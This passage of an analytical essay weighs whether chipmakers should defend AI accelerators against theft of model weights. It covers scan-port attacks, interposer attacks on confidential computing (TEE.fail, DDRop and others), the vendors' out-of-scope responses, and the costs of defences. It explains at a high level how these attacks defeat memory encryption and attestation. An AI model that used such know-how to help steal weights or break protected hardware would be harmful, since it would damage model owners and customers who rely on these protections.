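- locking the port according to the stage of the chip's life
- preventing outsiders from reading out its memory
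- requiring authentication to reopen the port
- disabling it permanently

A manufacturer can apply any of these to an accelerator without designing anything specific to neural networks, much as smart-card makers blew fuses in the 1990s. As far as the published record shows, designers have not added defences that keep scan usable while protecting the weights.

### Attacks that vendors rule out of scope

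Potluri and Aysu described showing that the attacks exist as the first step. For server chips, the next steps have often not been taken. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and proves its state to a remote user, so the server's operator can't read the program's data. NVIDIA says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that this protects model weights while a network runs, at up to 98% of normal speed.

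Each vendor has a threat model, a statement of which attacks its product should resist. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security study, notes that NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside. This exclusion presumably also covers probing a scan chain inside the package.

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection on Intel and AMD processors by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail, which they disclosed in October 2025, works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. An attacker can record the encrypted values and work out the data behind them. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that relies on the processor's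 protection. An owner who sends a decryption key only to machines that pass attestation could then send it to an attacker.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that silently discards writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The processor can't detect this because the memory encryption doesn't check whether data are the latest version. The designers left that check out so that the system could handle large cloud workloads. On Intel's platform, the researchers used the gap to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. The interposer costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

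| Attack | What a fix needs | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | changes to the processor's memory encryption | Intel: outside the protection it had described in 2021, though an optional mode on newer chips helps against Battering RAM |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | changes to the processor's memory encryption | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Running an attacker's code on AMD's security processor, 2025 | a firmware update | AMD: outside the threat model, but it issued updates |
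| DDRop, September 2026 | a freshness check in hardware | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

The vendors' responses depended on what a fix would require. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, which would take new silicon to fix, because physical attacks are out of scope. The attack in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also needs physical access, but new firmware could fix it, and AMD released updates as an extra layer of defence. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise left the company's earlier position unchanged.

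Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access. The objection is strong for a customer who distrusts the data centre's operator, since the operator can open the server. The vendors' position makes more sense when the operator is trustworthy and the building is secure. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they control, points out that installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine. Intel also tells customers to consider a platform's physical protection, and explains that operators can prove which machines are theirs. Smart-card makers could not rely on a secure building, because customers carry the cards with them.

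Vendors have also added protection that their stated threat models didn't require. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 left its on-package memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation encrypts both. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that probe on-package memory. The added encryption may reduce speed by as little as 2%, and NVIDIA can advertise it to companies that want to protect their weights.

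AMD sells protection against physical attacks on its reconfigurable chips separately. In February and September 2026, it said that attacks using light to read its older chips through the back of the silicon were outside those chips' threat model. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new versions of three chips in AMD's Versal AI Edge series, which are also sold in standard versions without the protection. The new versions have a second die on the back that senses tampering and can stop the chip from starting. Such a product takes more than a few months to develop, so the 2026 attacks can't have been the original reason for it, but they help AMD sell it to defence and financial customers.

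### Reasons to wait

A defence adds overhead to every chip, even if no theft ever happens. Suppose it adds 1% to the cost of a $20,000 accelerator, or $200 million across a million chips. If a theft of weights would cost $10 billion, the defence pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of that theft by more than two percentage points. The same budget has to cover defences against power analysis, fault injection, memory probing, software flaws and dishonest employees, and a thief who finds one route closed may take another.

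A cheap defence can be justified by a much smaller reduction in the risk of theft. The switches that would keep real weights out of the TPU's array during a test take an estimated 6,800 gates, or 0.03% of the gates in the array's flip-flops alone. At that share of the chip's cost, the million chips would cost about $6 million more, and the defence would need to reduce the chance of theft by only 0.06 percentage points. This leaves out design and verification work, and any harm from making chips harder to diagnose. Still, avoiding overhead is a good reason to leave out masking, but not switches this small.

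Whoever pays for a defence is often not the one who would lose from the theft. In the example, the manufacturer pays for the defence, but the owner of the weights suffers the $10 billion loss. A bank that orders smart cards both pays for the defence and bears the fraud losses, which may explain why card makers acted before anyone had published an attack.

Designers also have a technical reason to wait, since a defence that nobody has attacked may not work. The tutorial *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes several scan protections as "proposed (and broken)". The shift-and-leak attack defeated one of them, which uses secure cells to control the scan chain. Mode reset lasted about nine years before researchers published an attack that never leaves test mode. Mangard and his co-authors broke a masked AES circuit that had a security proof. An accelerator designer working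 only from the 2021 attack might clear the activation registers and leave weights readable in the SRAM scratchpads.

### Reasons not to wait

Manufacturers can update software after an attack appears, but much of a chip's protection cannot be changed once it leaves the factory. Researchers said that Starbleed, a flaw reported in 2020 in the encryption of AMD's older reconfigurable chips, could be fixed only by replacing the chip. New designs also take years. AMD expects to ship samples of its tamper-sensing chips in the second half of 2027. Chips sold before a new design arrives stay exposed for as long as they are in use.

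Stolen weights are also harder to replace than a stolen key. A bank that learns of a leaked key can cancel the card and issue another with a new key. A company whose weights leak can't disable the copy, even by training a replacement, which may cost a great deal (Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4).

In an article by Crisis Response, Aysu urges companies to add defences now against attacks that extract a network's parameters from its inputs and outputs, because adding them after someone has extracted the parameters would be too late. This is compatible with the 2021 claim, because designers can learn what to defend against from a demonstration by researchers, provided it comes before a thief uses the method.

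That condition may not hold for scan attacks on accelerators. The satellite television hackers had no reason to publish what they did, and neither would a test house that copied a customer's network. Researchers lack the equipment to try the attack on real chips, as Potluri and Koushanfar pointed out. If designers wait for a demonstration on a commercial accelerator and researchers can't get the access to carry one out, the lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low.

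A buyer's requirement can give a manufacturer a commercial reason to add a defence even if nobody has published an attack on its chip. The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-2, requires makers to restrict physical access to a module's contents. Karri argued in 2004 that this effectively prohibited scan, although the standard doesn't mention it. A customer who rents accelerators could similarly require the chip to clear its weights before any test, and ask the operator to prove that the test port is locked.
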